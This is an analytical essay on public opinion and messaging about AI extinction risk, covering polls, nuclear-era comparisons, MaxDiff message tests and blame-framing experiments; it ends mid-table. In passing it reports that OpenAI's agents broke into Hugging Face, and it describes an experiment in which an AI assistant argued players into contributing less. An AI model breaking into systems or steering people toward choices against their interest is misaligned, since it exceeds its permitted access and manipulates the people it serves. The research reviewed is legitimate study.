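*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, written by campaigners and researchers, advises against leading with extinction when talking to the public about AI. It also counts *The Day After* as a film that mobilised people, which is an awkward case for this advice because nuclear war is an existential threat too. The paper answers that nuclear war was not remote in 1983, since children learned about Hiroshima and Nagasaki at school and millions of people had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. People engage more readily with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through anything like an AI takeover.

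The premise about mobilisation is weakly supported. The paper cites a survey by Schofield and Pavelchak that recorded people's intentions, but Crossen and colleagues found no sign that people acted on them.

The argument about imagination is partly right. In a 1963 national survey of 1,434 Americans, described by Pomeroy, more than two-thirds remembered a film, programme or article about nuclear war or fallout shelters. Familiarity with such material is probably still one reason people think of nuclear war before AI when pollsters ask about extinction.

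But it doesn't seem to have made the danger feel personal. When Fiske and her colleagues asked people in the early 1980s what they imagined, the answers had about twice as much abstract content as concrete. People spoke of ruin and everything being gone, and they mentioned destroyed buildings more than human suffering, whereas Hiroshima survivors talked almost entirely about the suffering.

In the studies Fiske reviewed, support for a nuclear freeze hardly differed by age, and younger Americans were somewhat less willing than older ones to accept the use of nuclear force. This is evidence against the argument that memories of the war made the threat vivid, because people old enough to remember it should then have been the most opposed to nuclear weapons. The argument also doesn't fit the rise in pessimism as the war receded. About 40% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear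 war as poor in the 1950s, compared with about 70% in the early 1980s, and the obvious reason is that arsenals had grown. Few Americans had lived in a bombed city, however, so surveys from Germany, Britain or Japan would be a fairer test.

Americans took the threat of nuclear war seriously but did little about it, which is the harder problem for anyone hoping to make AI extinction easier to picture. People in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and most Americans expected to die if one happened. Yet they told researchers they seldom worried about it. Most never wrote to a politician, signed a petition or gave money to a campaign, even though they overwhelmingly supported a freeze on nuclear weapons. Fiske notes that most people do little in politics beyond voting, and that there was no evidence they expected their actions to make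 a difference.

A study of American high-school seniors between 1975 and 1984, which Powell describes, suggests that hopelessness matters more here than imagination. Students who often worried about nuclear war tended to be more interested in politics and more inclined to take part, but those who thought humanity would probably be wiped out tended to withdraw from politics. Worry and despair were uncorrelated, and the study can't show whether despair led to withdrawal, since alienated teenagers may be quicker to expect the end of the world. The finding should still concern campaigners who judge a message about AI by how much it raises people's estimate of doom, because a higher estimate could come with less willingness to act.

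## Why do so few people who fear extinction treat AI as a priority?

The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. While 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that a quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but didn't put AI among their top two issues.

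That leaves about 2% of voters, or some 60 people in the sample, who thought extinction likely and also ranked AI. About 7% of the people who expected extinction ranked AI, compared with 5 or 6% of everyone else. Because of rounding, the 7% could be anywhere from 4% to 11%. Even at 11%, nearly nine in ten people who expected extinction put two other issues first. Most of the people who ranked AI probably didn't think extinction likely, so they were presumably thinking of jobs or something else.

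Voters who didn't name AI may still care a good deal about it, because each could name only two issues and some may have put prices and healthcare first.

### Had AI moved up the list by autumn?

No pollster appears to have repeated The Argument's question after the incidents and warnings of the summer. The closest thing to a trend is Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, in which Americans are regularly asked to name the country's top problem without being given a list. In both August and September 2026, 1% named the advancement of computers or technology. The September survey is dated the 1st, a week before Coxon resigned, so it may have missed much of the reaction to his warning. The category is also broader than AI, although people who fear that AI will take their jobs may have answered "unemployment" instead.

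AI looks far more important in Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (October 2026), which let voters call any number of issues very important. Pew found that 44% of registered voters considered AI very important to their vote in the midterm elections, which placed it 11th of 16 issues. The 16 percentages add up to 823, so the average voter called about eight issues very important. AI came ninth among supporters of Democratic candidates, at 54%, and 12th among supporters of Republican candidates, at 34%.

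Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* is more dramatic, reporting that AI is a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. The underlying poll, by Blue Rose Research, may not conflict much with Pew's. Pew had abortion at 46%, gun policy at 45%, AI at 44% and the environment at 41%, so a small change in method could put AI ahead of all three. Gizmodo also describes voters who see AI as a risk to the economy, a view they could hold without fearing extinction.

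Most midterm voters put other issues ahead of AI. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reports that in the Associated Press's survey of these voters, about four in ten called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. That left only about three in ten for all other issues combined.

The gap also appears in Europe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

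### Explanations, mostly borrowed from other subjects

Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI regulation, wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete* with three colleagues. They propose three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction don't mobilise people, but acknowledge that they inferred all three from research in other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that these reasons apply to AI.

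One possible explanation is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of our own death make us defend our self-esteem and worldview, often by playing down or rejecting the message. The evidence comes from laboratory experiments and from research on subjects such as cancer care and advertising. If the theory applies to AI, it would help explain why many people reject the claim that AI could kill everyone. It explains less about The Argument's 27%, who accepted the claim but ranked other things higher. They may still avoid dwelling on it, as most Americans seem to have done with nuclear war in the early 1980s.

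People also underestimate exponential growth, and experiments have found this even among highly educated people who know about the bias. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) cites an estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete on its own has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Suppose a system can do a one-hour task today. At that rate, five years from now it could do tasks of

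2^(60/7) ≈ 380 hours.

Someone who expects it to gain one more hour every seven months would predict less than ten hours. Such a person could accept that AI might end humanity but assume their grandchildren will have to deal with it.

Many people who expect extinction seem to think it is far off. In Rethink Priorities' 2023 survey, more than twice as many people thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years as within ten. They may have misjudged exponential growth, or they may doubt that it will continue, as many sceptics do. When people say extinction is likely, pollsters could learn a lot by asking all of them when they expect it.

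The third reason is that people have nothing in their own lives to compare with an AI takeover. People remember information better when they relate it to themselves, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Remembering a list of words is very different from choosing political priorities, but there is at least some evidence about AI. In the study of British, American and Australian readers, stories about individual victims raised concern about AI more than statistics did. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Statement on AI Risk came out in May 2023 and otherwise stayed very low. Searches about AI and suicide rose far higher in August 2025, after news coverage of a 16-year-old's death, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. The researchers call search data volatile, and the curiosity behind a search may not last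 until the next election.

Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs explain their poll similarly. They think the danger stays theoretical until voters see AI affecting their lives, after which opinion can change quickly. As evidence, they point out that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make AI a priority.

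Voters neglect other abstract problems too. *Inflation Tops US Voter Concerns, National Debt Near The Bottom* (Rowland, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll for the news service The Center Square, in which 2,527 registered voters chose their top three issues from a list of 21. Inflation was chosen by 46%, and government spending and the national debt by only 13%, in a year when the federal government ran a $2 trillion deficit. The public opinion scholar Karlyn Bowman told Rowland that everyone feels price rises, but said of the debt, "People don’t think about them in their daily lives." Since fear of death isn't needed to explain why voters neglect the debt, it may not be needed to explain why they neglect AI either.

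But voters sometimes give abstract issues high priority. Three in ten midterm voters put the state of democracy first. More than half called government corruption "crucial" to their vote for Congress, slightly more than said so of the cost of living, according to Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). Most people don't encounter corruption in Washington in their daily lives, but they could vote against politicians they considered corrupt. By contrast, few Americans think either party is better at dealing with AI, so a voter who fears extinction may not know which candidate to choose.

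#### Cheap answers and powerlessness

Perhaps many people who call extinction likely don't believe it very firmly. Respondents can tick "likely" without giving anything up, but choosing AI as one of their two top issues means leaving out another. In the Yahoo poll of October 2025, many respondents called two contradictory statements about AI likely, which gives some reason to suspect that such answers aren't firm beliefs.

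No published study appears to have tested this explanation in the case of AI extinction. Economists often encourage honest predictions by paying people whose forecasts come true, but people who correctly predicted extinction wouldn't be alive to be paid. Researchers could instead give participants a small bonus and let them donate some of it to work on AI safety. If people who called extinction likely gave no more than others, their belief might be shallow, or they might think the money wouldn't help.

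Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver who compared AI to *Terminator*, told the Los Angeles Times, "I really don’t have anything I can do to control it". His main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. People in the Seismic Foundation's research also described technological change as something that happens to them. These comments show that some people feel powerless, but they don't show that this is why they rank AI low. Better evidence comes from the nuclear era, when American students who thought humanity would probably be wiped out tended to withdraw from politics.

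Some research suggests that wording can make people feel more in control of AI, but it does so by making them less afraid. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (FrameWorks Institute, 2026) used focus groups, interviews and survey experiments to test ways of describing AI. Researchers told participants that AI is a computer program that finds patterns in large amounts of data and isn't conscious. In the focus groups and interviews, people who had argued that AI could one day take over seemed reassured and began to talk about it as something humans can control.

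FrameWorks advises advocates who want to draw attention to bias and unfairness, and it treats the fear of an AI takeover as a misconception. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably object that an AI system doesn't need to be conscious to be dangerous. Campaigners against extinction from AI would need a message that leaves people worried and gives them something to do.

That would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could find voters who think extinction likely, tell a randomly chosen half about a specific bill and how to contact their representative, and then ask everyone to rank their top two issues. With about 300 people in each half, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 7% to 14% in the share who rank AI in their top two. They would need to screen about 2,200 voters to find that many.

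### Jobs first, extinction last

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested which messages about AI might lead people to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

The researchers used best-worst scaling, also called MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions, each time seeing four of the 18 messages at random and picking the most and least compelling. A person therefore saw each message about three times (15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3.3), and the whole sample saw each one about 3,500 times.

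The simplest score for a message is the number of times people picked it as best, minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of times they saw it. Suppose that five people all see the same four messages:

| Message | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 3 | 0 | (3 − 0)/5 = +0.6 |
| Children | 1 | 0 | (1 − 0)/5 = +0.2 |
| Weapons | 1 | 1 | (1 − 1)/5 = 0 |
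| Extinction | 0 | 4 | (0 − 4)/5 = −0.8 |

Best-worst scaling forces people to choose among messages, which is an advantage over having them rate each message from 1 to 5, because many people give nearly everything a high rating.

In the actual test, messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. The three messages about children worked about equally well. Existential risk scored lowest on average. It was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public".

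The scores can't show that an extinction message fails, because they only compare the messages with one another. The four scores in the example will always add up to zero, because every choice of a best message comes with a choice of a worst one. Extinction would score −0.8 whether all five people would have signed a petition after reading any of the four messages or none of them would have signed anything. A campaigner with room for only one message could still reasonably use the ranking to choose jobs over extinction.

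The test also didn't measure what anyone did. People may misjudge what would move them, and they can find a message compelling without being persuaded by it. In the AI Impacts polls, a text about AI and music was among the most compelling but among the worst at raising estimates of the danger. The test's researchers also held focus groups, which give a reason to doubt the top-ranked theme in particular. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message that worries people about work could therefore lead them to retrain instead of writing to Congress.

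With only three messages per theme, one bad message can also pull down the average a lot. In mental health, a single message about an AI therapist lowered the theme's score, which was about zero without it. If the scores of individual messages on a theme have a standard deviation of *s*, the average of three has a standard error of *s*/√3, or 0.58*s*, no matter how many people take part. Three different messages about extinction might do noticeably better, though they would have to score much higher to catch up.

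The researchers are advocates who had already argued on theoretical grounds against extinction messages, so they may not have written the strongest possible ones. But they also consider extinction a serious danger, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to come last.

The test ended the day before public figures called for a halt to the pursuit of superintelligence, and nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A year later, extinction still came last among the dangers covered in the ABC News poll of October 2026. The Pulse of NH reports that 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it, and 54% that economic inequality would grow, compared with 33% for extinction. The poll measured how risky people think AI is rather than what would make them act, but its results don't suggest that the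 events of 2026 moved extinction ahead of jobs.

However, they may have changed which messages about losing control are effective. Hacking came top in the ABC poll but wasn't one of the six themes in the 2025 test. The Engagious focus groups responded strongly to the Hugging Face story. A new test could include both that story and a general warning of extinction, and let respondents say that none of the messages would lead them to act.

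### What people support when somebody asks

In the CBS News and YouGov poll of September 2026, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but very few wanted to stop AI completely. CBS News gives two main reasons. Most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China to stay competitive, and many expected it to help with medical and scientific discoveries. They wanted companies and the government to manage AI together, because they tended not to trust companies to do so alone. Someone who fears AI but hopes it will help cure a disease has a reason to favour developing it slowly, but less reason to base their vote on stopping it.

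The AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, found something similar when it made people choose. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026, a week after The Argument's poll ended.

| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a temporary ban on more powerful AI | Standards, 66% to 21% |
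| A temporary ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | Ban, 63% to 17% |
| Local data centres without AI-specific rules or no local data centres | No data centres, 57% to 21% |
| Local data centres with AI safeguards or no local data centres | Data centres with safeguards, 47% to 38% |

Support for a ban on more powerful AI was 63% or 21%, depending on what other options people were given, so a campaigner for a halt and an AI company could each truthfully quote the figure that suits them. The AI Policy Institute interprets the 63% as showing that people don't want AI left unregulated, more than that they want a ban. That seems right, since few people chose the ban when they could choose standards instead.

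The wording probably raised support for the standards. That option promised to stop people from using AI to create bioweapons and AI from evading human control, while the "no regulation" option put all responsibility for illegal activity on users. But a poll with no link to advocates also found strong support for regulation. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports that in May, 80% of registered voters thought regulation should put protecting the public before promoting innovation, and 77% called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent.

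The institute's highest figures came from asking people whether they agreed with a statement, which didn't require them to give anything up. It found that 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 84% agreed that losing control of AI is a serious risk which Congress should make sure somebody addresses. The institute didn't define the off switch in its question, and its report lists possibilities as different as restricting access to chips, withdrawing a model from users and cutting power to a data centre. Voters might disagree much more about those specific measures.

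Democrats and Republicans are already less united on working with other countries, which any global halt would require. In the Fox News poll, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with others on regulating AI and 49% wanted it to act alone. Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, and six in ten Republicans opposed it.

So it can be true both that only 6% ranked AI as a priority and that 84% wanted Congress to deal with the risk of losing control. In the Engagious groups, even conservatives and liberals who didn't fear catastrophe backed safeguards such as government testing. Campaigners who want those policies may therefore gain little by persuading more people that extinction is likely. Most people already support the policies, but few of those supporters would change their vote over the issue.

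### Could other worries make AI a priority?

Politicians have little reason to fear voters who agree with a policy but whose vote doesn't depend on it. In April 2026, only 6% of senior congressional staffers expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterms, while 93% expected inflation to be, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that political elites and institutions largely decide the outcome when the public doesn't consider an issue important.

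They propose campaigning on harms people already care about and using the pressure to win broader rules. Outrage over chatbots and children, for example, could lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability for developers, all of which might also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They compare this with how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. They admit that a campaign about children might end with only age limits on chatbots, which would do nothing about superintelligence.

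Data centres have come closest to making AI a voting issue. Pew found in October that 61% of registered voters disliked political leaders who supported building data centres near them, and only 8% liked such leaders. Exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that big majorities of voters in the November elections opposed building data centres in their own community. Staffers might rank AI higher now than they did in April.

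Whether that would help with extinction depends on what opponents of data centres want. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, opposition to local data centres fell by 19 points when the alternative included safeguards on the AI inside them, so some people were objecting partly to unregulated AI. But the safeguards included both worker retraining and protection against extreme risks, and the survey can't separate their effects. If people mainly wanted the retraining, a politician could satisfy them without doing anything about superintelligence.

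## Do people act more when a group is blamed or when a problem is shared?

A warning about extinction from AI has no obvious culprit until somebody names one, whereas opponents of a data centre can usually name the company that wants to build it. Campaigners can accuse AI companies (a group-blame frame) or describe a race that everyone could lose (a shared-problem frame). Research on protest suggests that people are more likely to act when they have somebody to blame, while research on relations between groups suggests that they cooperate better when they feel they are on the same side. Most of this research is not about AI, and the two fields mostly measure different kinds of action.

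### Why blame might bring people out

In *Talking Politics* (1992), the sociologist William Gamson names three ingredients in the messages that movements use to mobilise people: injustice, agency and identity. By injustice he means moral indignation, which is more emotional than a judgement about fairness and requires people who are partly responsible for the harm. Earthquake survivors, for example, have little reason to protest unless someone is partly to blame, such as a builder who ignored the safety code. Agency is the belief that people can change things by acting together, and identity is the sense of a "we" who should do so. Polletta and Chen (2011) also write that a successful message should have a clear "we" who suffer the injustice and an obvious "they" who are responsible.

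Surveys of demonstrators fit this account. Ketelaars (2016), in *What strikes the responsive chord*, compared the reasons that more than 5,000 protesters gave for taking part in 29 demonstrations with the messages of the organisations behind them. The organisers' messages resonated more when they blamed a specific person or organisation than when they blamed intangible forces. "Competitive pressure" and "the AI race", the usual causes in a shared-problem frame, are intangible forces. But the surveys left out people who heard the same messages and stayed at home, so they can't show that blame led anyone to protest.

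Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008) drew on much more evidence in *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*, pooling 182 results on three predictors of protest: a sense of injustice, efficacy (the belief that the group can solve its problem by acting together) and identity (how strongly a person identifies with the wronged group or its movement). They separated incidental disadvantages, such as a rise in tuition fees, from structural ones, such as discrimination against women. The table gives the average correlations with collective action.

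| Predictor | All studies | Incidental disadvantage | Structural disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injustice | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Efficacy | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Identity | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

A correlation of 0.35 means that if half the members of a group feel wronged and half the group protests, about two-thirds of those who feel wronged will protest, compared with about one-third of the rest. That is a substantial difference, but most of the studies measured attitudes to protest or intentions to protest. The correlations for actual behaviour were lower, between 0.21 and 0.30.

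Feelings such as anger and resentment had a higher average correlation with collective action (0.49) than perceptions of unfairness did (0.34). Identifying with a movement (0.43) also predicted action better than identifying with the disadvantaged group alone (0.34).

In the social identity model that van Zomeren and his colleagues built from these results, identity leads to action directly, and also indirectly, because people who identify with a group are readier to feel that it has been wronged and to believe that it can win. They estimated the strength of each path from 27 samples with 3,084 people. The direct path from identity to action was 0.21. Identity also predicted injustice (0.26) and efficacy (0.19), each of which predicted action with a strength of 0.28. The total effect of identity is therefore

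0.21 + (0.26 × 0.28) + (0.19 × 0.28) ≈ 0.34,

and more than a third of it runs through injustice and efficacy. If the model is right, a message that blames AI companies but leaves people feeling powerless uses only part of what gets people to protest.

Campaigners should be careful about applying these numbers to a message, because joining a protest may itself make people angrier and identify more strongly with a movement. Reassuringly, van Zomeren and colleagues found similar correlations in studies that could show cause and studies that couldn't. But when Agostini and van Zomeren (2021) repeated the analysis with 403 samples and 123,707 people, they classed only nine of their 259 results on injustice as able to show cause. The average correlation in those nine was 0.29.

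The other reason is that the correlations are based on anger people already feel, whereas a campaigner has to make them angry first. If a group-blame message raised anger by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of anger raised actual participation by 0.25 standard deviations, the message would raise participation by only 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 2,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect.

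It's also unclear which group people would identify with. The studies were about students, women, ethnic minorities and other groups with their own grievances, whereas extinction would kill everyone, including the engineers who built the system. But a company's plan to build superintelligence is a recent decision that somebody could reverse, so it resembles an incidental disadvantage more than a structural one. Injustice and efficacy predicted action better when the disadvantage was incidental.

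### Why one inclusive group might work better

The psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio developed the common-ingroup identity model, which builds on people's tendency to favour members of their own group. If members of two opposing groups come to see themselves as one group, they should begin to favour each other too. *Precious beyond measure*, a paper on approaches to diversity, cites evidence that people who do this have more positive attitudes towards each other. In the case of AI, the shared group would be humanity, including those accused under a group-blame frame.

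AI companies and governments would have to carry out any slowdown, and people who feel under attack may be less willing to cooperate. According to *Support for Social Change Among Members of Advantaged Groups*, a sharp division between "us" and "them" increases favouritism and hostility, which can make members of an advantaged group less willing to support change. But warmer attitudes are only a first step towards cooperation, because an AI executive could come to like her critics and still refuse to slow down while a rival was catching up.

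Appeals to shared humanity could also weaken protest. *Appealing to common humanity increases forgiveness but reduces collective action among victims* (Greenaway, Quinn and Louis, 2011) reports an experiment with 109 people that emphasised either the humanity that victims and perpetrators of historical atrocities share or their separate identities. Members of the victim group who read about common humanity were more forgiving but had weaker intentions to take collective action. They also identified less with their own group, which seemed to explain both effects, as the social identity model would predict.

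The result may not hold for other groups. Uluğ, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of common humanity on forgiveness and collective action*, ran three experiments with a total of 569 Alevis, a religious minority found mainly in Turkey. The appeal to common humanity changed neither their forgiveness nor their intentions to act. In the first experiment it also failed to make them think more in terms of common humanity, so that experiment was a weak test. Alevis described their community's norms as humanist and peaceful, so the message may have added little to what they already believed. Greenaway worked on both papers, which makes it less likely that the newer team misunderstood her method. It remains uncertain whether talk of shared humanity discourages protest at all, and all four experiments were about past atrocities, whereas no AI company has yet caused a catastrophe that people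 could forgive.

People may not have to choose between the two identities. Psychologists use the term dual identity for the view that two groups are distinct but also belong to a larger one. Someone could blame AI companies for the danger and also think that their employees would die in the same catastrophe. This view could support joint action, such as a petition that both engineers and their critics sign. *With or without you*, a study of groups in conflict, notes that joint action appears to be less common than action by a disadvantaged group alone, although allies from the other side can bring resources and access to decision-makers. Strong loyalty to one's own group helps ordinary protest but may hinder joint action.

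### What players do when everyone can lose

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, turned the shared problem into a game. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated part of it, sets out the rules:

1. Six players each receive €40.
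2. In each of ten rounds, each player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund.
3. If the fund reaches €120, everyone keeps whatever they haven't put in, and the fund pays for a newspaper advertisement about the climate.
4. If it falls short, the players lose everything they have left with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the version.

Each player's fair share is €20, or €2 a round. The table compares what each player can expect to take home if all six pay their share and if nobody pays.

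| Chance of disaster if the group falls short | Everyone pays a fair share | Nobody pays |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 |

In the 90% version, every player does far better if the group succeeds, yet only about half the groups reached the target. Across all versions, most groups missed it. A player who expects the other five to put in €24 each can pay nothing and keep €40. A player who expects the others to pay nothing should also pay nothing, because their own €40 wouldn't be enough to reach the target. So knowing about the danger isn't enough to make people cooperate, since they also have to trust each other to pay.

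*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a similar game in which groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Players who were already inclined to cooperate kept contributing even when the fund had fallen behind, while determined free riders ignored the messages. A shared-problem message may therefore work mainly by stopping willing people from giving up.

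#### Messages that encourage and messages that excuse

*AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether outside messages can change how such a game goes. In the experiment, 1,283 people played 307 games in groups of about five, with a flood as the imagined disaster. In each of five rounds, players received ten tokens and needed to contribute an average of six. If they fell short, they had an 80% chance of losing that round's remaining tokens. The stakes were small, since a player who contributed six tokens in a successful round earned 20 cents.

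Players in the control group made their choice. The others made a first choice, read a fixed message or chatted with an AI assistant for at least 30 seconds, and could then change it. The assistant either encouraged higher contributions or made excuses for lower ones. In half of the AI groups, it also tailored its arguments to whether a player had seemed cooperative or individualistic in an earlier test.

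| What players saw | Rounds won out of five | Average contribution (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 3.75 | 6.30 |
| Fixed message urging high contributions | 3.76 | 6.35 |
| AI encouraging cooperation | 4.29 | 6.62 |
| AI encouraging cooperation, tailored | 4.20 | 6.57 |
| AI excusing selfishness | 2.54 | 5.62 |
| AI excusing selfishness, tailored | 2.04 | 5.41 |

The fixed message, the closest to an ordinary campaign slogan, made almost no difference over the whole game. Groups with the cooperative AI won about half a round more than the control group, but the AI's effect faded after the first round. The selfish AI reduced its groups' total by between 1.2 and 1.7 rounds, and its effect was still significant at the end. Møller and colleagues conclude that it may be easier to entrench selfish behaviour than cooperation.

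The difference in size is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The control group won 3.75 of five rounds, so the cooperative AI could add at most 1.25, while the selfish AI could take away all 3.75. The cooperative AI achieved 36% to 43% of its possible gain, and the selfish AI caused 32% to 46% of its possible loss. The selfish AI also suggested larger changes, typically cutting a contribution by two or three tokens, whereas the cooperative AI suggested adding one. Relative to the size of these suggestions, players changed their contributions by about as much in either direction.

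The difference in how long the effects lasted is harder to dismiss, although a small effect near the top of the scale would also lose statistical significance sooner. Selfishness may sustain itself in this game because players who see their group fall short learn that they can't rely on others. Contributions in one round did influence contributions in the next. Players also argued more with suggestions to raise contributions than with suggestions to lower them.

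An appeal to self-interest may also work. The tailored cooperative AI significantly raised contributions only among individualistic players. Its instructions for those players were to avoid talking about the group and to present a contribution as insurance for their own earnings. Similarly, someone who doesn't care about humanity as a whole may still want to protect their own family from a catastrophe.

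None of Møller and colleagues' messages blamed anyone, so their experiment doesn't show whether blame would have worked better. Blame might even give people an excuse not to act, because someone who thinks extinction risk is entirely the companies' fault may feel that the companies alone should deal with it.

The game also differs from the situation of most people who hear about AI risk, because each player controls part of the solution. An ordinary voter can't directly slow down an AI laboratory. The companies and governments in the race are the nearest equivalents to the players, and the public's role is closer to that of outsiders pressing them to act.

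### Experiments that change who gets the blame

In *Playing the blame game*, Mayer and Kohl (2024) randomly assigned American students to read one of two texts about plastic waste. The texts were nearly identical, except that one held consumers responsible and the other held manufacturers responsible. Students then rated their support for two kinds of regulation from 1 to 5.

| | Consumers blamed (51 students) | Manufacturers blamed (62 students) |
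|---|---|---|
| Rules to hold consumers accountable | 3.68 | 4.10 |
| Rules to hold manufacturers accountable | 4.64 | 4.71 |

Mayer and Kohl conclude that blaming consumers makes people defensive and lowers support for rules that would affect them. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Their *p*-value of 0.036 for the first row counts only differences in one direction, although they hadn't predicted a direction. The usual two-sided test gives about 0.07, just short of significance, and this was one of five outcomes they tested. No group read a neutral text, so blaming manufacturers may have raised support instead. They also dropped nearly two-thirds of their original 310 students, many for reading too fast.

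Blaming manufacturers didn't noticeably raise support for rules on manufacturers, but that support was already close to the maximum of 5. Campaigners against AI companies could run into the same problem. Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll already preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation, so blame has limited room to win over more. Those campaigners lack people who will act on their support, and the students who read about manufacturers were no more willing to cut their own plastic use than the other students.

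Mayer and Kohl also describe earlier experiments, each of which compared two messages about an environmental problem:

| Topic and participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change, Americans | China or the United States to blame | More concern, and more support for climate policies, when the story blamed China |
| Climate change | Individuals or society responsible | No significant difference in support for policies |
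| Air pollution, Korean restaurant owners | Local sources, including restaurants, or China to blame | Stronger intentions to cut emissions when the message blamed local sources |
| Trampled plants, visitors to a Canadian park | "Your feet have trampled the vegetation" or a plain request to stay on the path | Fewer people left the path after reading that they had caused the damage |
| Food waste | Consumers or grocery stores to blame | Less confidence in being able to prevent waste when the message blamed consumers |

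Two of these results seem to contradict each other. Americans cared more about the climate when somebody else was at fault, but Korean restaurant owners were readier to act when they were at fault themselves. This may be because the researchers asked different things of people. Expressing concern or supporting a policy takes little effort, and people can do either without feeling accused when outsiders are blamed. Restaurant owners and hikers could fix part of the problem themselves, so a message about their own part in it gave them something to do.

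Most people see AI companies as outsiders and can't make AI safe by changing a habit. If the pattern holds, blaming companies should raise concern and policy support more than personal effort. The same message would mean something very different to an employee of an AI company. She could feel accused and become defensive, like a consumer who reads about food waste, or she could see something she can change, like the restaurant owners. These experiments don't show which is more likely.

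#### When the news blames the protesters

Campaigners who blame a powerful group may be blamed in return. In *Do Words Matter?*, Bechtoldt, Testori and Beersma (2026) tested whether hostile news coverage of climate activists makes people less willing to pay for climate action. They checked their materials in a first experiment with 555 people, then ran the main one in Britain with a final sample of 1,907. Participants earned up to £2 by counting zeros in grids of numbers, read a short news-style report, and then decided how much of this to give to a climate charity. The report described either moderate or radical protest, in either a neutral or a negative tone.

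On average, people gave 22.9% of their earnings after a neutral report and 20.2% after a negative one, a difference of about five pence for someone who had earned the full £2. The 95% range for the difference runs from almost zero to 5.3 percentage points (*p* = 0.052), so the negative tone may have reduced giving slightly or not at all. Giving differed by 1.2 points between reports of moderate and radical protests, which could easily be chance.

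The reports changed what people thought of the activists much more than how much they donated. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated moderate protest 15 points more acceptable than radical protest, and rated protesters 5 points higher after a neutral report than after a negative one. Anyone who had measured only these ratings might have expected support for the cause to collapse. Donations are better evidence because they cost people something. But donating to a charity isn't the same as joining a protest, and hostile coverage might discourage people more from joining the activists it criticises than from donating.

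### The missing experiment on AI

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people a group-blame or a shared-problem message about AI extinction and then recorded what they did. The closest study, Petersen and Almor's (2025) *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, examines how wording affects blame. Students read about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital and killed one. One version described the chatbot as an agent that tried to help and made an error, and the other described it as a tool that a company had created.

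The 122 students in the final sample held the company most responsible, with an average of 71 out of 100, followed by the AI (49) and the patients (42). Students with little experience of AI blamed the system more when the text described it as an agent. In a statistical model, this wording also seemed to reduce blame on the company, but the company's simple average was slightly higher in the agent version (72) than in the tool version (69), so that result needs repeating. Petersen and Almor didn't measure whether anyone wanted to do anything about the problem. Their study is still a reason to be careful with wording, since "AI could kill everyone" and "companies are building AI that could kill everyone" may lead readers to blame different parties.

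A direct test would need at least five randomly assigned groups:

| Group | What participants read |
|---|---|
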